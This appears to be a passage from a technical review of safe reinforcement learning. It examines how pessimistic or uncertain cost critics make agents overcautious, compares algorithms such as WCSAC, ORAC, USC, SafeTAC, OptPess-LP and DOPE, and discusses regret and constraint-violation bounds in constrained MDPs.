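Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps and two actions. The known action gives a reward of 0.5 and never incurs a cost. The new one gives a reward of 0.8 and incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.2. The limit on average cost is 0.5 per step, so the agent could take the new action every time and get 0.3 more reward per step. The agent starts without this information and estimates the new action's cost by averaging the costs it has observed.

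A greedy agent tries the new action once. One time in five it incurs the cost, which puts its cost estimate at 1, over the limit, so it never tries the action again. It then loses 0.3 on each of the remaining 999 steps, or about 300 in total, so the expected loss from a bad first try is about 60. The agent may also abandon the action after a good start. If it gives up as soon as its running average exceeds 0.5, it eventually abandons the better action 25% of the time, which raises the expected loss to about 75.

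Now suppose that the new action is too dangerous because it incurs the cost 80% of the time. The first try still goes well one time in five, and the agent then wrongly concludes that the action is safe. It keeps taking the action until the running average exceeds the limit, which takes 3.3 more tries on average and incurs a total cost of about 2.7. The agent therefore corrects this mistake after a few violations, whereas if it wrongly concludes that a safe action is dangerous, it avoids that action for the rest of the 1,000 steps.

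The same asymmetry affects cost critics, although Gao and colleagues point out that overestimates have the advantage of not spreading far. The policy avoids actions with high cost estimates, so those estimates rarely enter the targets for earlier states.

Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that it occurs even if a learner samples a disappointing option less often rather than avoiding it entirely. In the paper's example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new samples dilute an early average of +1 to 1/6, while one new sample dilutes an early average of −1 only to −2/3. The expected final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative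 average.

Action noise therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. Soft actor-critic still takes unpromising actions, but less often than promising ones, so it may overestimate the cost of the unpromising ones for a long time. Denrell's proofs cover averages and similar simple rules, not neural networks. The bias disappears as samples accumulate. This overestimation can coexist with the underestimation that pessimistic critics are meant to correct, because the actor picks actions whose cost estimates are too low and leaves the estimates for rejected actions too high.

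In the two-action task, requiring a minimum number of tries remedies the problem with little loss. If the agent takes the new action ten times before judging it, the chance of rejecting it at that point is 0.6%, and the expected loss is about 2. The ten tries have an average cost of 0.2 each, well within the limit.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in a two-action task with noisy rewards and no safety cost. It tests two standard algorithms, one that adds a bonus for uncertainty and one that picks actions using randomly drawn plausible values. Over 5,000 steps, the lost reward rose much more steeply below the best amount of exploration than above it. In theory, the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of steps if exploration is above a threshold, and as a power of that number if it is below. If the power is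 one half, going from 1,000 to 100,000 steps multiplies the loss by ten, compared with 1.7 for the logarithm. This favours exploring too much over exploring too little, but a wrong choice in that task loses only 1 in reward on average.

### Two paths through GuardedMaze

In tasks that take many steps, a greedy agent can also get stuck because no small change to its policy brings any reward. McCarthy and colleagues show this in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two paths to a goal. The agent loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps and receives 16 points at the goal. An episode ends after 100 steps if the agent hasn't arrived.

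The short path crosses a cell that costs 2 when empty and 20 when guarded, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. The long path always costs 4. The cost budget is 5, and for the risk-averse agents it applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

If a guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path has an expected cost of 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7, which is within the budget. But the worst 5% of episodes all contain a guard, so their average cost is 20. An agent that constrains only expected cost should take the short path, and a risk-averse one should take the long path.

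Apart from a small bonus described below, an agent that goes nowhere scores −32 and incurs no cost. If it follows the long path part of the way and turns back, it still scores −32 and may incur the cost of 4. Only a complete trip raises the score, so staying away from both paths is a local optimum.

The table shows how many of ten training runs ended with the agent taking the long path. With SAC-Lag, which constrains the average cost, the agent ended up taking the short path in all ten.

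| Chance of a guard | Expected cost of short path | SAC-Lag | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0% | 30% | 80% |

ORAC, which adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC, found the long path in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for WCSAC. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner without exploring the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues put a bonus of 1 point there for both agents to encourage exploration.

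When the chance of a guard was 15%, ORAC found the path more reliably than WCSAC, but not faster. The reported averages are 230,000 steps for ORAC and 308,000 for WCSAC, but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs averaged about 180,000. When the chance was 10%, ORAC's successful runs were also faster, averaging about 204,000 steps compared with 250,000 for WCSAC.

McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC gets stuck because it overestimates the cost of the long path. The success rates fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because ORAC uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost estimates. Optimism also doesn't always prevent overcautious behavior, since the ORAC variant timed out many times in the overtaking tests.

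### How pessimism flattens the gradient

A pessimistic critic can also stall learning by distorting the slope of Q_C, which the actor needs to move away from danger. Suppose three steering commands have failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A critic that adds 0.9 to each and caps its estimates at 1 outputs 1 for all three. The slope is then zero, so it gives the actor no direction toward the safer commands.

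Without the cap, adding the same amount to every estimate would not change their slope. The estimates can still flatten if the critic adds most where the true cost is low. For example, if it raises the estimate for an unvisited gap from 0 to 6, the same as for the hazards on either side, the estimates no longer steer the actor towards the gap.

False cost slopes in safe areas can also make the policy overcautious. Suppose the estimated return rises by 0.3 per unit of movement towards the goal and the true cost is zero throughout. If the critic wrongly predicts that cost rises by 0.2 per unit, then at λ = 2 the actor's objective changes by 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1 per unit, and training moves the robot away from the goal. A higher λ increases the effect of such errors.

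*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) measured these distortions in CarGoal2, where a simulated car has to reach a goal among 20 hazards. Compared with the true cost map, the mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for a plain safety critic and 1.95 for CSC, the conservative critic that overestimates risk on purpose. CSC was nevertheless the best overall at separating hazardous areas from safe ones. The error measure doesn't distinguish slopes that are too flat from slopes that point the wrong way.

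### Concentrating pessimism where data are thin

Bethell and colleagues' own method, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), adds little pessimism where the critic has plenty of data and more where it has few. For each recorded step, it computes an uncertainty score

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the cost estimate with respect to the critic's parameters. The sum covers all the steps in the training batch, and δ is a tiny constant. The score is low if many other steps in the batch would change the parameters in the same way. If 50 steps have the same gradient, and no other step affects those parameters, each one scores about 0.02. A step whose gradient resembles no other scores about 1.

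The weight on pessimism is log(1 + u), doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. The unusual step therefore gets a weight of 0.69 and each of the 50 similar ones gets 0.02, a ratio of 35 to 1. The weight multiplies a term that should raise the cost estimates of randomly drawn actions relative to that of the recorded action. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would lower them. This contradicts Bethell and colleagues' description and is presumably a misprint.

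A second component, called refinement, is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. It picks the most uncertain steps in the batch and moves their cost estimates towards a weighted average of the costs at nearby, less uncertain steps. If two neighbours at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 have costs of 0 and 0.2, the nearer one counts three times as much and the target is 0.05. This works if similar actions have similar costs. At the edge of a hazard zone they don't, so the average may blur the boundary that the critic needs to learn.

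Without refinement, USC earned similar rewards in the navigation tasks but had higher costs, for example 8.0 instead of 6.3 per training episode in CarButton2. In this task, the car must press the correct button among 14 hazards, including three wrong buttons. CarButton1 is an easier version. The table shows results from ten test episodes per task, with a cost budget of 5. DDPG is the underlying algorithm with no safety mechanism.

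| Agent | CarButton1: reward | Cost | Success | CarButton2: reward | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5.36 | 71.4 | 90% | 9.09 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Plain safety critic | 2.63 | 0 | 50% | 0.11 | 0 | 0% |
| CSC | 3.96 | 7.9 | 70% | 6.33 | 14.1 | 80% |
| USC | 6.41 | 15.9 | 100% | 8.51 | 13.6 | 100% |

The plain safety critic was the best agent in CarButton2 when judged by cost alone. It had no violations, but it earned a reward of only 0.11 and never pressed the right button.

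This result complicates the case against pessimism, because the plain critic is the one without a deliberate upward bias. Bethell and colleagues blame its unreliable gradients, but they report slope errors only for CarGoal2, where the plain critic's slopes were more accurate than CSC's. In CarButton2, CSC solved 80% of the episodes and the plain critic solved none, so slope error in one task evidently doesn't predict which agent will freeze in another.

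### The figures behind USC's headline claims

In the published abstract, Bethell and colleagues claim that USC reduces safety violations by about 40% and the error in cost gradients by about 83%. The first figure matches a comparison with DDPG, which ignores cost. In CarButton1, average training cost fell from 9.50 with DDPG to 6.01 with USC, a 37% reduction. The other safety critics had slightly lower costs than USC in that task, with the plain critic averaging 5.96 and CSC 5.57.

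The second figure is relative to the plain safety critic, and reflects a fall in slope error from 0.58 to 0.10 in CarGoal2. Relative to CSC, the reduction would be 95%. Neither figure measures whether USC keeps to its budget, and in four of six tasks it didn't, either in training or in tests.

| Task | Cost budget | Training cost | Test cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.05 | 20.2 |
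| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.01 | 15.9 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 6.32 | 13.6 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 5 | 3.20 | 2.45 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In CarGoal2, USC barely exceeded the budget during training, but its test cost was four times the budget. The average test costs in the three harder car tasks are imprecise, because they come from only ten episodes and the standard deviations exceeded the means. Even so, USC's advantage over the other critics is that it completes the tasks, though often at a cost well above the limit. It also takes longer to train, and each run in the button tasks took 20 hours, compared with 12 for the other methods.

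### Robots that freeze in place

In 2022, before researchers had critics designed to prevent this failure, Kim, Heo and Oh warned in *SafeTAC* that an agent that focuses on safety without exploring properly may learn to freeze in one place. They proposed a different entropy bonus, based on Tsallis entropy, which encourages random exploration but lets the policy stop sampling clearly poor actions.

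After training in simulation, several agents each controlled a wheeled robot for ten episodes. The robot had to drive to a series of goals without hitting obstacles, and entering the hazardous area around an obstacle counted as a violation.

| Agent | Reward | Violations | Episodes ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTAC | 21.4 | 20.7 | 0 of 10 |
| TRC | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0 of 10 |
| WCSAC | 1.9 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
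| CPO | 7.4 | 616.1 | 8 of 10 |

TRC is an on-policy method that, like WCSAC, constrains the worst outcomes. On the real robot, WCSAC was the only agent with no violations, but it earned less than a tenth of SafeTAC's reward. Which of these two agents did better depends on how harmful it is to enter a hazardous area. Kim and colleagues score their simulations by dividing reward by one plus the number of violations. By that formula, WCSAC would score 1.9 on the real robot and SafeTAC 1.0.

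The SafeTAC ablation also suggests that the choice of policy update, as well as exploration, helps prevent freezing. It replaced SafeTAC's update, which is similar to CPO's, with an ordinary Lagrangian one and kept the entropy bonus. In a simulated navigation task, the score fell from 10.1 to −0.15, although total violations during training hardly changed (118,000 compared with 119,000). Kim and colleagues likewise attribute WCSAC's caution to a Lagrange multiplier that rose too high, which would make an agent overcautious even if its cost estimates were correct.

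### When standing still is the right answer

An agent should avoid a risky move if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. The robot described earlier can't tell whether an unfamiliar patch of floor is a doormat or a thin cover over a stairwell. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, and would earn 0.5 per step on the familiar route or 0.8 on the route across the patch. Crossing safely gains about 300. A fall destroys the robot, which loses the 500 it would have earned on the familiar route. Crossing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a stairwell is below 300/800, or 37.5%.

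If the fall also does damage worth 10,000, the chance of falling has to be below 2.8%. With only ten steps left, it has to be below 0.03%, because the robot would have little time to use what it learned. In a constrained problem, standing still is also correct when every policy that moves would exceed the budget.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) formally studies the choice between acting and abstaining. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either runs an existing policy or abstains. If it abstains, it always earns zero and doesn't learn what acting would have earned. If it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation.

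They prove that if every situation lies at a distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of rounds, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round approaches zero. They conclude that the agent should then always abstain, which holds if L is large enough. In the two cases their proof compares, with T = 1,000 and L = 2, one bad try leads to a loss of 1,999, while always abstaining forfeits at most 1,000. With L = 0.5, a bad try loses only 499, so trying once has the better worst case.

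When some situations are closer than others to the familiar one, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and stops acting where the data already show harm. Its average loss then approaches zero, but the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation. The guarantee is therefore weak for a robot with many sensors.

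Their model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash, and a quadcopter that cuts its motors falls. Such systems need a safe fallback, such as pulling over or landing, and the agent should compare exploration with that fallback instead of with inaction.

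## Whether an agent can learn without any violation

A safe fallback also determines how much an agent can learn without breaking its limit. Without one, even a perfect algorithm may have to risk a violation.

### Why zero violation requires prior knowledge

A robot that can't tell whether a patch of floor hides a stairwell can avoid the risk by turning back. Suppose instead that it must take one of two actions it has never tried. In world A only the first action is unsafe, and in world B only the second is. The robot's observations so far are the same in both worlds, so it takes the first action with the same probability p in each. It violates the limit with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the robot violates the limit with probability at least one half.

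To avoid this gamble, the robot must either be able to refuse both actions or have prior knowledge that rules out one of the worlds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) likewise states that learning in a CMDP without violations requires further assumptions.

A cost budget leaves some room for experiments because it limits expected cost and does not forbid every unsafe step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, the budget is 25, and the agent knows a policy with an expected cost of 5. Before each episode, it could switch to an untried policy with probability q. Even if the untried policy has a cost of 1 at every step, the expected cost is 5(1 − q) + 100q, which stays within the budget as long as q is at most 21%. If the known policy had an expected cost of 24, q could be at most 1.3%.

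The slack is the difference between the budget and the known policy's cost, and it limits how much the agent can risk while it learns. With a budget of zero there is no slack, so the agent cannot experiment this way.

### How violations can cancel out

Theorists measure learning over K episodes with two totals. Reward regret is the return the agent has missed compared with π*, the best policy within the budget:

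Σ [J_R(π*) − J_R(π_k)]

where π_k is the policy in episode k. Cumulative violation is the corresponding total for cost:

Σ [J_C(π_k) − d].

A bound that grows more slowly than K means that the average per episode approaches zero.

With a budget of 25, expected costs of 45 in one episode and 5 in the next give a total violation of zero, because the first is 20 over budget and the second is 20 under. Reward regret can cancel in the same way, because an unsafe policy may have a higher return than π*. If π* has a return of 10 and the two policies have returns of 14 and 6, the total regret is also zero. An agent could alternate between these two policies forever, exceeding the budget in every other episode, and both totals would still be zero after each pair of episodes.

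A stricter count, like the one Stooke and colleagues use in their experiments, keeps only the positive part of each term:

Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

The two episodes now have a total violation of 20. A bound on this total also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total is at most 1,000, no more than 200 episodes can exceed the budget by 5 or more. Bounding the net total gives no such limit, which matters for a drone that hits a wall in one episode and flies too carefully in the next.

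### Learning without a known safe policy

Efroni and colleagues assume the least. Their optimistic planner, OptCMDP, requires only that some policy meets the budget, and the agent doesn't need to know which one. Its √K bounds on reward regret and violation both use the strict count, and neither depends on slack. By the two-worlds argument, an agent that doesn't start with a policy known to meet the budget must sometimes violate it.

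The drawback of OptCMDP is that it needs a lot of computation. Before each episode, it solves a linear program with on the order of |S|²|A|H variables, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion variables. A second version adds an exploration bonus to the estimates instead of searching over plausible models, which reduces the number to about a million, but the term in its bound that does not depend on K is larger.

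Their Lagrangian algorithms avoid the linear program, but they need some policy to be strictly below the budget, and their guarantees cover only the net totals. Part of their regret bound is proportional to how much less return this policy earns than π*, divided by the policy's slack. Efroni and colleagues believed the weaker guarantee reflected how these algorithms behave, not just a gap in the proof.

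### Zero violation with a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can use a known policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, adds a margin to every cost estimate, and this margin is large for actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent follows π₀ until the estimated cost of π₀, including the margin, is comfortably within the budget. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among all policies whose raised cost estimates are within the budget.

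With high probability, no policy the agent uses exceeds the budget, and reward regret grows as

H³√(|S|³|A|K) / (d − c₀)

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on K.

A simplified version of the argument explains why the slack, d − c₀, appears in the denominator. Suppose π* has a cost of exactly 25, the budget, and the margin is currently 2. The estimate for π* is then 27, so the agent may not use it in every episode, but it could use π* in most episodes and π₀ in the rest. If π₀ has a cost of 5, replacing a tenth of the episodes lowers the average by 2, which is enough. If π₀ has a cost of 21, the agent has to replace half of them. The share of reward the agent gives up is therefore the margin divided by the slack. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the losses over K episodes add up to a multiple of √K.

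Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows the value c₀ but not a policy that achieves it. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, tightens the budget by an amount that shrinks over time, so that λ rises sooner. Its net total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, with a similar bound on regret. Because the total is net, later caution can offset early violations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in its first episodes.

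### Optimism about reward with pessimism about cost

OptPess-LP can be so cautious that it hardly explores. When Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues implemented it for *DOPE* (2021), it stayed with its safe policy for long periods. Their algorithm, also called DOPE, keeps the pessimistic cost estimates but is optimistic in two ways. It adds a reward bonus for rarely tried actions, and it plans with the most favourable model of the environment that fits the data. The favourable model could make a dangerous policy look safe, so they made the cost margin large enough to cover that error as well.

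DOPE also needs a safe policy, and it needs to know that policy's expected cost. It has the same guarantee of zero violation with high probability, and its regret bound is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|:

H³|S|√(|A|K) / (d − c₀).

Before it can explore, DOPE has to follow the safe policy for a number of episodes on the order of

|S|²|A|H⁴ / (d − c₀)².

One of their test problems has three states, two actions, six steps per episode and a budget of 3. The safe policy has a cost of 0.6, so the slack is 2.4 and the formula gives 4,050 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the safe policy had a cost of 2.7, the slack would be 0.3 and the formula would give 259,200 episodes. In another test problem, a device streams media through a buffer that holds up to 20 packets. This problem has 21 states and ten steps per episode, and the formula gives about 550,000 episodes,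 even though the safe policy uses only a fifth of the budget.

In both problems, with results averaged over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP's violations added up to a large total. DOPE also had much lower regret than OptPess-LP. Safe policies with less slack led to slightly lower regret, the opposite of what the bound suggests. This is probably because a less cautious policy earns more reward during the long initial phase, an advantage the worst-case bound leaves out.

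### Lagrangian learning without cancellation

Most deep agents use a Lagrange multiplier rather than linear programs, so the open question was whether a Lagrangian method could bound violations under the strict count. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proved such a bound for an algorithm that first follows a strictly safe policy and so has no violations in that phase. Müller and colleagues object that its later phase takes too much computation.

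Their own algorithm needs no initial safe policy, although it assumes that one exists. It addresses the oscillation of λ that makes cancellation possible. The policy receives an entropy bonus, and λ loses a small fraction of its value in every round:

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)

with λ kept between zero and a cap. The loss, controlled by τ, works like friction and damps the swings, much as the proportional term does in the PID method.

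Friction makes the policy settle slightly over budget, because the formula gives J_C − d = τλ when λ stops changing. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.14, the excess is 0.14. Müller and colleagues therefore make τ smaller when they plan more episodes, but a smaller τ takes longer to damp the oscillation.

The bounds on reward regret and violation both grow as K^0.93, using the strict count. Because 0.93 is so close to 1, halving the bound on the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if the bound on total violation grew as √K. The constants also grow as the slack shrinks, and the proof's settings for η and the cap on λ depend on the slack, so a designer needs at least a rough idea of it.

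In a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary Lagrangian algorithm kept oscillating and violating the constraint, while the damped version settled on a safe policy. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for this test because the theorem's settings would have needed far more episodes to show a benefit.

The table compares the guarantees. Only the growth with K and the main effect of slack are included.

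| Method | What it assumes about safe policies | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | One exists | √K, strict count | √K, strict count |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | One exists with some slack | √K, net total | √K, net total |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP | The agent knows one with some slack | √K / slack | Zero |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | The agent knows the cost of one, but not the policy | √K / slack | Constant, net total |
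| Bura and colleagues | The agent knows one and its cost | √K / slack | Zero |
| Müller and colleagues | One exists with some slack | K^0.93, strict count | K^0.93, strict count |

"Zero" in the table means that each policy's expected cost stays within budget, but a single episode can still go over.

### Expanding a certified safe set with CoLSAFE-MDP

A single steep slope could overturn a planetary rover, so a safety constraint that holds only on average is not enough. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) requires every state the agent enters to be safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the state is safe if g(s) is at least h. For the rover, g is minus the gradient of the ground, so a slope limit of 29 degrees gives h = −tan 29° ≈ −0.554.

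The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, starts with a set of states known to be safe, exact knowledge of where each action leads, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that g can change per unit of distance. The two-worlds argument doesn't hold under this smoothness assumption, which rules out a world in which a cliff lies right beside flat ground.

The algorithm expands the safe set as follows:

1. It estimates g at each state by averaging noisy measurements from nearby states, and computes a lower and an upper confidence limit.
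2. It certifies a new state if a certified state at distance x has a lower limit of at least h + Lx. The agent must also be able to reach the new state and get back.
3. It uses the upper limits in the same way to find states that might be safe but lack certification.
4. Among certified states that are one action away from such a state, it picks the one with the widest confidence interval, travels there through certified states and takes a measurement.

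In the experiments, L was 0.08 per grid cell. A lower limit of −0.40 at the rover's cell is 0.154 above h, which is enough to certify cells up to 1.9 cells away. The rover can therefore move to a neighbouring cell but can't yet certify one that is two cells away.

Once the confidence intervals in the certified set are narrow enough, the agent stops expanding the set and starts maximising reward inside it. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state in either phase. They also prove that exploration ends after a finite number of moves and that the final policy is close to the best policy restricted to the safe space.

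The second guarantee is looser than the first. Averaging over neighbouring cells introduces an error of up to 0.08 in the experiments, which more data cannot remove. If the agent explores until its estimates are accurate to within 0.1, the theorem allows the final policy's return to fall short by 20, where the maximum is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. For a grid of 1,600 cells and the noise level in the experiments, the worst-case limit on exploration is more than 13 million moves. Murali and colleagues expect exploration to be much faster in practice because each measurement also provides information about neighbouring cells.

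The same error makes the rover overcautious. On a wide strip of ground that slopes at 25 degrees, the lower limit is about −0.546, even with unlimited data. This is above h, but by less than the 0.08 needed to certify the next cell. The rover therefore cannot cross the strip, although all of it is safe.

Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm on terrain data from Mars, with randomly generated rewards. It had no violations, while SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, had one. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, because each new measurement requires only a small, fixed amount of computation. They claim that the algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their reported count of 1,979 exceeds the number of cells in the grid.

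### What carries over to deep actor-critic agents

All these proofs rely on confidence intervals that hold for every state and action at once. In Liu and colleagues' proof, the width of an interval is proportional to 1/√n, where n is how many times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step of the episode. A robot with continuous lidar readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so n is nearly always 0 or 1.

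A neural critic avoids this problem by generalising from similar states, but its error in a state it has not visited has no guaranteed limit. Disagreement between critics is only a rough substitute for a confidence interval. The failure bound in Conservative Safety Critics includes an error term that the agent cannot calculate in advance.

Some of the theory is useful as design advice, even without the guarantees. A designer who can choose between several safe starting policies should consider their slack as well as their reward. A deep agent could also copy DOPE by using an optimistic upper bound on reward and a pessimistic upper bound on cost, whereas ORAC uses a lower bound on cost to choose where to explore. Researchers who train Lagrangian agents can report the strict count without relying on the theory.

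Theorists are also replacing visit counts with methods that suit larger problems. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions, so the agent has to learn only the weights. Its bounds on regret and violation grow as √K and depend on the number of weights instead of the number of states. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) is closer to deep learning because the agent also learns the functions. It bounds regret and a "soft" form of violation, and its confidence terms depend on the size of a set of candidate models. Neither paper guarantees zero violation.

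Other researchers start from methods that already work with large or continuous state spaces. Murali and colleagues cite a 2025 policy gradient method by Ni and Kamgarpour that keeps the policy within its constraints throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues classify it as an interior-point method, which stays inside a limit by applying a penalty that grows as the limit gets closer. They object that such methods often neglect exploration and so may not find the best policy unless the starting states are varied enough.

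SOOPER and ActSafe come closest to combining safe exploration with neural networks, but their theorems assume a model whose uncertainty estimates are reliable. Wendl and colleagues suggest improving the estimates after training by recalibration, which adjusts the predicted uncertainty to match the errors observed on real data. But those data come from places the agent has already visited, so recalibration cannot confirm that the estimates are right when the agent first enters an unfamiliar place.
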